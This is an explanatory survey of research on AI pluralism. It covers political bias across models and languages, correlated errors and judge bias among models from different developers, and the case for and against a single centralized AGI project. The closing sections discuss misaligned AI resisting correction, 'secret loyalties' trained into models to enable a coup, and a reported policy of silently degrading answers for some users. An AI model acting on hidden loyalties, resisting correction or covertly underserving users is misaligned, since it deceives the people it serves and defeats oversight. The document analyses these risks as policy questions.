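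These findings are compatible with Barmettler's. Barmettler summarises *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) as concluding that Chinese models favour centralised government and Western models favour liberal democracy. Buyl and colleagues asked about political figures, many of whom a government might care about, but few governments outside Switzerland care how a model answers a question about the Swiss minimum wage.

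Refusals, omissions, and false answers add no viewpoint to public debate. Pan and Xu found, for example, that one Chinese model misidentified Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. The main benefit of having models from both countries is that users can find information in one that is missing from the other. That requires access to both, and China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023. Models with very different values can exist while most people in a given country can use only one kind.

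### The language of the question

Switching languages can change an answer more than switching models. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write supporting, opposing and neutral passages on 14 topics in 16 languages. For each combination of model, language and topic, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish supporting from opposing passages, then used it to place the neutral passages on a scale between the two. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in where neutral passages fell, topic for 26% and model for 12%. No language's neutral passages fell consistently on one side across topics. In a separate test, all 11 models gave more help to the same side on each of three topics: gender, immigration and climate change.

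The method probably understates how much models differ, because it measures each model against that model's own idea of the two sides. If one model's arguments for and against a policy were both well to the left of another's, the two models could still get the same neutrality score. Systematic variation was only 12% of the total. The rest came from the wording of individual prompts, so users may be steering models without meaning to.

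Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced the language effect partly to training data. In a widely used collection of web text, 1.64% of the Chinese documents overlapped heavily with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about China in Chinese and in English, translated the answers into one language, and had people judge which of each pair was more favourable to the Chinese government. The judges picked the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time. For questions that were not about China, they picked it about half the time.

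The pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues examined 37 countries whose main language has few speakers elsewhere. The less free a country's press was, the more favourably models from both OpenAI and Anthropic tended to describe its government in the country's own language relative to English. Two competing American developers can therefore pass on the same government's influence without either intending to. A second developer offers little protection against this unless it selects its training text differently.

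In *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026), a survey by the Canadian developer Cohere, many people reported that they had to switch to English to use AI and that the answers showed little understanding of their culture. Cohere sells multilingual models, so it has an interest in this finding. But if it is right, people in many countries already get their answers in English, with another culture's slant.

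### Could one model serve everyone?

If users could tell a single model whose viewpoint to take, a society might have a variety of viewpoints without paying for several frontier developers. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways one model could be pluralistic. Suppose 60% of a population supports a new tax and 40% opposes it.

An Overton-pluralistic model, named after the range of opinions the public considers acceptable, sets out the reasonable positions on the tax and the case for each. A steerably pluralistic model adopts the viewpoint its user selects, so a socialist and a libertarian can each get an answer that follows from their own principles. A distributionally pluralistic model supports the tax in 60% of its answers and opposes it in 40%. This last kind suits a researcher simulating an opinion poll, but it would be a strange source of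 advice, since each user would get a view at random.

Sorensen and colleagues report evidence that standard alignment, the training that makes a model helpful and acceptable to its users, may reduce this third kind of pluralism. In the tax example, if 60% of the people who rate a model's answers prefer support for the tax, the model earns the highest average score by supporting it every time. Its answers then become nearly unanimous, even though only 60% of the raters preferred that position.

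Better training might fix that, but all three forms still need someone to set the limits. The first requires someone to decide which positions are reasonable. The second requires someone to decide which viewpoints the model will adopt, how faithfully, and what it says to users who never choose one. The third requires someone to pick the population. If there is only one model, its owner makes all these decisions, subject to government requirements. A petitioner in Beijing cannot get help from a Chinese model by choosing a different political viewpoint from a menu if the developer has ruled out the request.

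Owners have already changed such limits abruptly. Waight and colleagues note that xAI acknowledged that a change to its software had steered Grok towards a particular political topic, and that Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people after users publicised historically inaccurate ones. In both cases, dissatisfied users could switch to a competitor. If there were only one model, an independent board or a court could supervise its owner, but users who disagreed with the supervisors would have no other model to switch to.

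*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* argues that a system also fixes what counts as a harm, a benefit or valid evidence, and that pluralistic methods can leave those categories unchanged. These limits can be unintended and hard to see, and users can't ask for an alternative to a category they haven't noticed. For instance, a model might fairly present every side of a dispute over a river but treat the river throughout as a resource, although some of the people involved regard it as an ancestor.

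The position paper *Model Plurality* therefore argues for variety among models as well as within each one. This means variety in the training data, the architecture (the design of the network), the training method, and the organisations that build and use models. The paper's main reason is that values change. A model that reproduces today's range of opinion, however fairly, may make it harder for people to arrive at views that nobody yet holds. Models built on different assumptions might leave more room for such views.

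That benefit is speculative, and the paper doesn't measure it. Barmettler's results also suggest that competition won't produce this variety on its own, since the leading models from 19 families gave more similar answers than politicians from the same Swiss party did. For most everyday requests, a steerable model probably gives people more variety than a choice between three or four similar ones. Having several owners is mainly useful when one of them won't let its model be steered.

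### Would separate models sort people into camps?

Models with distinct values might also divide a society. If conservatives used one assistant and progressives another, each group could hear its own assumptions repeated, and the two would have fewer shared facts to argue from. RadicalxChange's *Why I Am a Pluralist* distinguishes kinds of pluralism that treat a society's groups as fixed from its own kind, in which their continual change is essential. An assistant for each existing camp would suit a pluralism of fixed groups, but the essay's kind needs people to move between assistants and come across views they did not ask for.

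None of the studies above measured whether users sort themselves by assistant. On most questions of domestic policy, today's models are too similar for the choice to matter much, although language and nationality already divide users more sharply. Having a single steerable model wouldn't remove the danger of sorting. If every user set it to agree with them, it could sort people more finely than any newspaper, and nobody outside the conversation would know. Showing the range of reasonable answers by default would help in both cases. Making it easy to put one question to several models would also help, but only in a society that has more than one.

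### Do many versions of one open-weight model count?

LeCun starts from the value of a diverse press but proposes a single shared base model. He expects the diversity to come from the companies, governments and charities that adapt it. Whether this amounts to pluralism depends on how much they can change the model.

Waight and colleagues showed that further training can change a model's political answers considerably. They took Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, and continued its pretraining on news articles that the Chinese state had scripted. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. After 64,000, its answer to whether China was an autocracy had changed from yes to no. Someone with better intentions could presumably use the same technique. But in Tapestry's own test, survey answers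 changed and behaviour did not, so questionnaires may be a poor way to judge an adapted model.

Some traits of a base model also survive adaptation. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research by Naseh and colleagues in which the political censorship of DeepSeek's R1 model persisted across languages and passed to models distilled from it. A developer who adapts a model without testing for such traits could pass them on unknowingly. This matters more if there are few base models to choose from. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, LeCun said in July 2026 that the West no longer had a credible provider of open AI platforms, and that the remaining ones were "all Chinese".

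Adapted versions therefore provide partial pluralism. They let many organisations, instead of one owner, decide what an assistant will say and refuse, which answers much of the complaint about steering. They vary less in what the base model learned during pretraining, because few adapters can afford to replace it. They also depend on somebody continuing to publish good base models. LeCun argued inside Meta for the release of Llama 2, and an industry of start-ups followed, but French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that Meta has since become more closed. Adapters can keep the copies they have, but to stay near the frontier they need new ones from a frontier developer.

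## Do models from different developers fail in different ways?

A second model can catch the first one's mistakes only if it doesn't make the same ones. When two models from different companies both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer far more often than they would by chance. Researchers disagree about how much of this overlap comes from similarities between the models and how much comes from the questions themselves.

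### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured the overlap in models' errors on two public leaderboards. One, run by the company Hugging Face, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. The other, Stanford University's HELM, had answers from 71 models, many of them proprietary, to 14,042 questions.

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. HELM's questions have three wrong options each, so two models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time. Most of Hugging Face's questions have nine, so on those they would agree a ninth of the time.

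| Leaderboard | Models | Agreement expected by chance | Average agreement when both were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 0.127 | 0.423 |
| HELM | 71 | 0.333 | 0.600 |

Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than chance would predict. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so a buyer who used one to check the other would have caught almost none of those errors. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

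In a regression, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points to a pair's predicted agreement on Hugging Face but only 2.2 on HELM, where accuracy mattered much more. For two HELM models of average accuracy from different companies, the regression predicts agreement of about 60%. If both are one standard deviation above average, or better than roughly five models in six, the prediction rises to about 74%. The most accurate models on HELM thus shared more mistakes with models from other companies than average models shared with models from their own company.

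Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A κ of 0 means that two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and a κ of 1 means that they always agree. Two independent models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree on about 81.3% of them, which is the 81% that both get right plus a third of the 1% that both get wrong. If two models with that accuracy agree on 90%, they are 8.7 percentage points above chance out of a possible 18.7, so κ is about 0.46. The full version of κ also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option.

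Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in its group, so the similarity could not come from a company building one of its models on another.

Similarity also matters when one model marks another's work, which developers now rely on because human markers are slow and expensive. In a study by Goel and colleagues, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked answers without a key. It passed 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from one of Meta's Llama models, even though the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%. The bias also extended to models from other developers. All nine judges in the study gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even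 after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Choosing a judge from another developer therefore does not guarantee an independent opinion.

### Twenty employers and twenty models

Kim and colleagues studied how shared mistakes might affect job applicants. They had 20 models from Meta, Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. They then simulated a market in which up to 20 firms recruit for the same job, and each firm ranks the applicants and interviews the top quarter.

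If 20 firms each chose 25% of applicants to interview, independently and at random, an applicant would get no interview with probability 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. When each firm used a randomly assigned language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If all the firms had used the same model, 75% would have got none, because every firm would have interviewed the same people. Variety among the models helped a lot, but the 20 firms still excluded about as many people as five or six firms choosing independently at random would have.

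Some of those exclusions were probably right, because certain résumés fit a job badly and 20 careful human recruiters would also agree on many rejections. The 0.3% baseline assumes that firms ignore qualifications, so the gap between 0.3% and 20% overstates the harm. As long as the firms used different models, it mattered little which ones. Exclusion was somewhat higher when every firm used models from one company, or when firms used only the latest model from each company, but in both cases it was much closer to the level under random assignment than to the level with a single shared model.

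Kim and colleagues also simulated a market in which each firm had one job to fill and each applicant could accept one offer. Firms hired the best applicants least often when they all used the same model, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory predicts. Firms did best with the latest models, which were more alike than a random selection of models but also more accurate. But applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all the firms shared a model, as Peng and Garg had predicted. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. With a shared model, someone who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, compared with about seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants at random.

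### What a vote among models adds

If models made independent mistakes, a buyer could get very reliable answers by taking a vote among mediocre models. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven developers. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each model was right between 64% and 72% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. The actual vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two similar tests, the best model was right more often than the majority vote.

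Kohli expresses the loss as an effective number of votes. For n models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n−1)ρ).

The number of independent votes that nine models are worth falls from nine to one as the correlation between them rises from zero to one. The average correlation in Kohli's panel was 0.39, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more models at the same correlation would hardly help, because the total can never exceed 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a related result that if every pair of models is equally correlated, a panel's error rate can level off above zero as the panel grows.

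In Kohli's tests, the correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Models that share a defensible minority reading of a sentence would therefore all be marked wrong, which may make the panel look worse than it is.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) leads to a similar conclusion with newer models. It tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while the best single model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

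The comparison puts voting at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the panel gave every model an equal vote, including models that scored as low as 0.577. The vote still beat the average score of 0.746 by almost 0.1 and lost to only four of the 15 models. A lawyer would therefore gain from a vote unless they already knew which model was best at Colombian law, in which case they would do better to use that model alone.

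Manrique and colleagues infer that the 15 models collectively know the answers because at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. That inference is weak because, with four options per question, 15 models guessing independently at random would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵). *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 frontier models, found that the share of questions every model failed was close to zero on multiple-choice tests but above zero in open-ended mathematics and coding. For one set of difficult science questions, the share was close to zero when the models saw answer options and above zero when they didn't. This share limits every way of combining models, since no method of choosing among answers can succeed when all of them are wrong.

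*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that a correct answer can still win with less than half the votes if the mistaken voters all disagree with each other. For example, if 40% of models solve a problem and the rest each give a different wrong answer, the correct answer wins. On the Colombian questions, the mistaken models mostly agreed with each other, so voting was much less likely to correct their errors.

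### Forecasts from three companies

Models also share errors when they predict events. For *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The outcomes were already known, but the prompts did not reveal them. Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Across the three pairs of models, errors correlated at 0.77 on average. Removing questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training raised the average to 0.78.

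Spiro concludes that the three work almost as a single oracle, but the definition of error inflates the correlation because both forecasters' errors contain the same outcome, which neither could know. If two people forecast events that happen half the time by each drawing random numbers between 0.3 and 0.7, their forecasts would be unrelated, but their errors, measured this way, would correlate at about 0.95. Spiro notes that errors among human forecasters typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3. That would answer the objection if the human figures came from the same calculation on similar questions, but it is unclear whether they did.

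All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault. Averaging their forecasts would leave that bias in place. The human crowd on Metaculus was also considerably more accurate than any of the three, though these models are now well behind the frontier.

### Are the models alike, or are the questions hard?

Two models may fail the same questions simply because those questions are hard, as two students who have never met might. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that this weakens much of the evidence for monoculture. Their criticism comes from inside the field, since Garg co-wrote the leaderboard study with Kim and Raghavan developed the original theory of monoculture with Kleinberg.

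Any claim that models agree too much needs a baseline, or null model, for how much they would agree if they were independent. Kim and colleagues assumed that a mistaken model is equally likely to choose any wrong option. Goel and colleagues adjusted for each model's accuracy. Neither baseline accounts for some questions being harder than others.

Two models' mistakes can be correlated just because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and two models each get 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones right. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent within each half. Both models are then wrong on 0.25% of the easy questions and 30.25% of the hard ones, or 15.25% overall. Each model is wrong on 30% of the whole test, so if their mistakes were independent across it, both would be wrong on only 9%. The difference amounts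 to a correlation of about 0.30.

To allow for difficulty, Jo and colleagues borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory. It gives the probability that model j gets item i right as

Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ).

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, and aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the sum into a probability. Jo and colleagues fitted this formula to answers from the same two leaderboards and looked for agreement it could not explain. The models looked strongly correlated when the researchers assumed every item was equally easy, but much of the correlation disappeared when they let difficulty vary, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

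They treated each answer option as a separate item, so "difficulty" here includes how tempting a particular wrong answer is. If every model chooses the same tempting wrong answer, their method can count it as a hard item, whereas Kim and colleagues would count it as a shared mistake. The wrong answer is equally bad for the person who receives it, but the distinction affects whether another developer could help. Another developer cannot help with a question that any system would get wrong, but might help with one that only models built in the usual way get wrong.

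An analyst can also keep making the null model more flexible, with no natural place to stop. Jo and colleagues prove that a flexible enough null model can account for any pattern of agreement. In the extreme case, the analyst could list, for each question, the models that will fail it, which would leave no agreement to explain.

Monoculture is harder to detect when the models being compared are more alike, because analysts usually have to estimate how hard a question is from how many models fail it. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the questions that all of them failed looked hard, so the models seemed independent. When they added models from other companies, some of which got those questions right, the same OpenAI models began to look alike. The same thing happened with simple programs that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty programs of one type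 appeared independent until programs of other types joined the sample.

Jo and colleagues say they can't tell whether the low correlations on HELM mean that its models are independent or that they are all so similar that the sample can't reveal it. The results are clearer for the Hugging Face leaderboard, which has more varied contributors. Its models fell into two clusters, which matched the models' origins, such as a common contributor or model family, better than their overall accuracy or skill in particular subjects. Some monoculture therefore remains there even after allowing for difficulty.

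One solution is to measure difficulty without using the models. Kohli used the amount of disagreement among the 100 human annotators, and found that it explained only 6.8% of the gap between the actual vote and an independent one. Dividing the questions more finely by difficulty raised that to 13.5%. A question that people find easy but every model fails counts as a shared model error in Kohli's analysis and as a hard question in Jo's. Kohli's approach is more useful for judging whether a human reviewer would have caught the mistake. But disagreement among people mainly measures ambiguity, so it can miss questions that are clear but hard.

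Researchers can also overstate how correlated models' errors are by measuring how often their answers agree. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) calculates that the votes of five models are worth about 1.6 independent evaluations. That calculation measures how much more the votes cluster than they would if every package had the same chance of a "yes". The votes of five perfect models would also cluster, so part of the apparent loss of independence may come from the models agreeing on correct answers.

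### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Many requests have no right answer, and if models respond to them in similar ways, users get less variety. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They scored the similarity of each pair of answers using software that converts texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Average scores for pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in an advertisement for phone cases. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models gave answers that appeared to form two clusters, one around a river and the other around a weaver.

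Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined these results and objected mainly to the baseline. Jiang and colleagues had compared their similarity scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which averaged between 0.1 and 0.2. But two answers to the same request share a subject, and usually a length and tone, so Schaeffer and colleagues scored pairs of answers that met the same request with different ideas, such as one describing time as a river and another describing it as a thief. The median score was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, the level at which Jiang and colleagues saw convergence. Pairs in the original study passed that level two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains, but it is much smaller than the first comparison implied. In the current version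 of the Hivemind paper, Jiang and colleagues describe the unrelated requests as a reference for scale, not a matched baseline.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that the answers did not form two clusters. They had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. In answers from 43 of the original study's models, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. In a new sample from 15 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models, 80.5% of answers used a river, and the rest used a wide range of less common images. The corrected description shows hardly more variety than the original. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so it makes the problem look worse than it usually is.

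Nobody yet knows whether people would give more varied answers. Comparing time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, and human writers might choose it almost as often. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers online, but they suspected that language models had written most of them and did not use the results as a baseline. They leave open whether the Hivemind exists. They found that rewording a request, for example by telling the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. A user who wants less predictable answers can try rewording the request without changing supplier.

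### Why models make the same mistakes

Developers train their models on much of the same public web, including state propaganda, so the models can learn the same errors. Models may also pick up common human biases. Spiro found that the subjects where the three models were most biased were mostly ones where human forecasters had been biased before ChatGPT existed, though this comparison covered only five subjects.

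Similar methods probably add to the effect. Most developers use the same basic network design, the transformer, and then train their models to follow instructions and please human raters. Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models were more similar, and that this trend was stronger in models with this later training. Mamba, a different network design, did not seem to bring much more variety, which suggests that the data and later training matter more than the architecture. None of these studies changed one ingredient at a time in frontier models, so it is uncertain how much each contributes.

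Distillation, which means training one model on another's output, adds to the overlap. It sometimes happens by accident, when text written by one company's model ends up in another's training data. The same shared methods can spread security weaknesses, so an attack designed for one model may work on others. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) found this among models distilled from a common parent.

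Errors are also correlated across developers. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated unknown quantities. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 estimates were only about as informative as 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family did not have detectably more similar errors than other models.

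A less worrying cause is that better models converge on the truth. As they make fewer careless mistakes, more of their remaining errors are on questions that are ambiguous, unusually hard or have a wrong official answer. Suppose the official answer is wrong on 2% of a test's questions. Those questions could account for at most a fifteenth of the apparent errors of a model that scores 70%, but up to two-fifths for a model that scores 95%, and two excellent models would give the same answer to every one of them. Manrique and colleagues found a flawed question of this kind in their own benchmark, where one answer option read "thirty percent (10%)".

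Two models can also make fewer mistakes in common even as their errors become more correlated. If each is wrong 20% of the time and their errors correlate at 0.3, both are wrong on 8.8% of questions. If each model's error rate falls to 5% and the correlation doubles to 0.6, both are wrong on about 3.1%. The second model is then right on a smaller share of the questions the first gets wrong, but the user is much safer because both are wrong less often.

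### What a second developer protects against

The correlations above don't weaken the protection a second developer gives against problems at one company, such as an outage or a change in what the owner lets its model say.

A second developer also helps with mistakes peculiar to one model, which are still common. On 67% of the Colombian questions, some models were right and others wrong. When models disagree, at least one is wrong, which is a good reason to consult a person or look up the law, though the disagreement doesn't show which model to believe. Agreement is much less conclusive. When all nine of Kohli's models gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent models of that quality would almost never have been wrong together.

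Choosing a checker from another company may matter less than choosing an accurate one. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of open-weight models judge whether claims were true, and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

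How often two models make the same mistake depends on each model's error rate as well as on how their errors correlate. Suppose a buyer's first model accepts 10% of false claims. A checker from another developer that also accepts 10%, and whose errors have a correlation of 0.26 with the first model's, would leave about 3.3% of false claims undetected. A checker from the same developer that accepts only 5%, with a correlation of 0.36, would leave about 2.9%. The checker from the same developer is better in this case, though it would be useless if that developer went offline.

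Adding models from more developers does little to reduce errors that come from shared sources or from information that all the models lack. Several of the hardest Colombian questions concerned a document that the models had not received, or a court ruling too recent to be in their training data. A sixteenth model with the same gaps would have had the same difficulty, but giving one model the document might have been enough. A hospital or court that wants protection from such errors should test pairs of models on its own cases, using answers that experts have established independently, because it can't tell from the developers' names or the models' separate scores which mistakes they share.

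## Would a single, well-governed project be safer than several?

A second frontier developer gives users a backup and sometimes a second opinion, but it is also one more organisation that could build something dangerous. People who argue for a single project are mostly thinking of AI well beyond today's, namely artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people, and the superintelligent systems that might follow it. Such a system might be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend and may resist correction. Or a small group might use an obedient system to seize power. Merging the developers could reduce the danger from misaligned AI but increase the danger that whoever controls the merged project will seize power.

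### The case for one project

Proposals for a single project differ mainly in who would run it. A commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, prefers a coalition of companies and countries that would design secure chips and data centres and agree on how to scale AI safely past human level. *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear* supports MAGIC, an international laboratory that would share its breakthroughs only after proving them safe, while a global moratorium would stop everyone else from training AI above a set amount of compute. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants to take the technology away from "oligarchs", although a government could own several AI companies without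 merging them.

A merged project would have no domestic competitor, so it could spend an extra six months on safety tests without losing customers. It could pool the chips, money and researchers that several companies now divide. Thieves would have fewer networks to attack. Fewer teams would decide for themselves whether a new system was safe to switch on, so one team's poor judgement would be less likely to endanger everyone.

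All this assumes that the single project is careful. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* warns that an incautious or insecure project could damage national security more than the present arrangement.

### Why competitors might neglect safety

According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), AGI is faster and easier to build without regard for safety, so the least careful competitor may finish first. Even developers who would rather be careful can have a reason to hurry.

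Suppose two laboratories are equally close to AGI. Each values finishing first at 100 and finishing second at nothing, and a disaster would leave both with nothing. If both are careful, each has a 50% chance of finishing first, and the risk of disaster is 5%. If only one hurries, it is certain to finish first, but the risk rises to 15%. If both hurry, each again has a 50% chance of finishing first, and the risk is still 15%.

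If both laboratories are careful, each can expect 0.5 × 0.95 × 100 = 47.5. If only one hurries, it can expect 85 and the other gets nothing. If both hurry, each can expect 42.5. Each laboratory therefore does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had been careful, with three times the risk of disaster. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman analysed a more general race in *Racing to the precipice* (2016) and found that adding teams can increase the danger.

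The outcome depends heavily on how bad it is to lose. If finishing second is worth 90, perhaps because the runner-up can still sell its own AGI a few months later, two careful laboratories can each expect 0.95 × 95 = 90.25. Hurrying would now bring only 85, so caution is the better choice as long as each trusts the other to be careful. A merger ends this race by removing the rival, but any arrangement that made second place tolerable and let each laboratory check on the other would also end it.

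In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the winner of such a race could completely dominate the losers, and they conclude that countries should cooperate instead. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other big AI company agreed to one. He replied, "I think so," and added that he had always hoped the laboratories would collaborate as AGI approached (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026).

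### Racing at home and with China

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2024) examines how merging all Western AGI projects would affect racing, political power and security.

They expect a merged project to reduce racing among Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still compete with each other, and regulation could slow separate companies without merging them. Competition also gives companies reasons to be safer. They can look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and win customers who want safe products and can recognise them. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a counterexample, since the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions and a competitor offered them.

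The effect on racing between the United States and China is harder to predict. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and pooling its chips would bring AGI three months closer. If nothing else changed, the American project would then have nine months to spend on safety before China caught up. Hadshar and Davidson point out that speeding up could therefore reduce racing later.

But China might merge its own developers in response, perhaps faster. The American project could lose time to bureaucracy or produce fewer new ideas. China might also try to delay it, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it hard to order a pause. Hadshar and Davidson therefore can't say whether a merger would increase or reduce racing between the two countries.

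### Political power and the risk of a coup

They object mainly to the power a single project would hold. Companies that compete for customers have to sell good models cheaply and soon. A single project could keep its best systems to itself, leaving everyone else with much weaker ones. It would probably also be closer to the government, if only because a president has time to deal closely with one project but not five.

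Hadshar and Davidson worry especially about secret loyalties, in which someone trains an AI system to serve one person while it appears to serve everyone. If the government and the army used that system, that person could use it to stage a coup. Rival developers have the expertise to detect such tampering and a commercial reason to expose it. But they can test only the systems they can access, so they too might miss a secret loyalty in a model that its developer used only internally.

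Outside scrutiny becomes more important as AI replaces staff. *Liberty by Design* points out that employees can refuse unethical tasks or alert the public, and that most soldiers would not fire on civilians even under orders. A commander with a fully automated army would not need soldiers' consent. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that a single organisation with ultimate power would attract ruthless people to its top jobs. Foreign governments that expected it to take over the world might also attack it first.

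As safeguards, a single project could license its models to many companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them, and the law could bar the project from political lobbying or buying media companies. Hadshar and Davidson consider these safeguards weaker than real competition, because a government can reverse a policy, while a company that stops serving its customers loses them to a rival. They had seen no plan that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own rules.

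Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026) made a similar complaint about the few companies that already control the frontier. Anthropic had adopted a policy that let its product silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing models, then reversed it after researchers objected. Konwinski mainly objected that Anthropic had assumed the decision was its to make. But unhappy customers could also switch to Anthropic's competitors, and a single project with no competitors would have had less reason to reverse the policy.

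Konwinski wants universities, companies and governments to fund an open research commons with access to frontier-scale compute, on the principle that "safety is error correction". Konwinski admits that the commons could not match the budgets of the largest laboratories. It might therefore be more useful as a check on frontier developers' work than as another frontier developer.

Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), observes that every major technological revolution has brought calls for central management or public ownership. That history is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it does not settle whether private firms can safely run AI, as they can the telephone, or whether it is too dangerous to leave to them, as nuclear weapons are.

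### Protecting the weights from thieves

A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and could probably use the government's best defences. But it would also be a more valuable target. Suppose three projects each face one serious attempt to steal their weights, and each attempt has a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 27%. Merging the projects might halve the chance that any one attempt succeeds, to 5%. But if the merged project attracted six serious attempts instead of three, the chance of a theft would still be about 26%.

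A larger project also gives spies more ways in, because it has more employees and buildings. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would do more to stop ordinary thieves than China, which has the resources to attack a well-defended project and would have a stronger motive to do so. They also think the US government could require several companies to have strong security, or provide it for them, though they do not claim to be security experts.

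Their best guess is that a merger would be bad overall because it would concentrate power, but they call this very uncertain. They say they could be wrong if regulators fail to restrain separate companies, if China can't keep up with a merged American project, or if someone designs a project with reliable checks. They also put the chance that misaligned AI causes a catastrophe below 10%, which is lower than many others in the field estimate. A reader who put it at 50% could accept most of their analysis and still prefer a merger.

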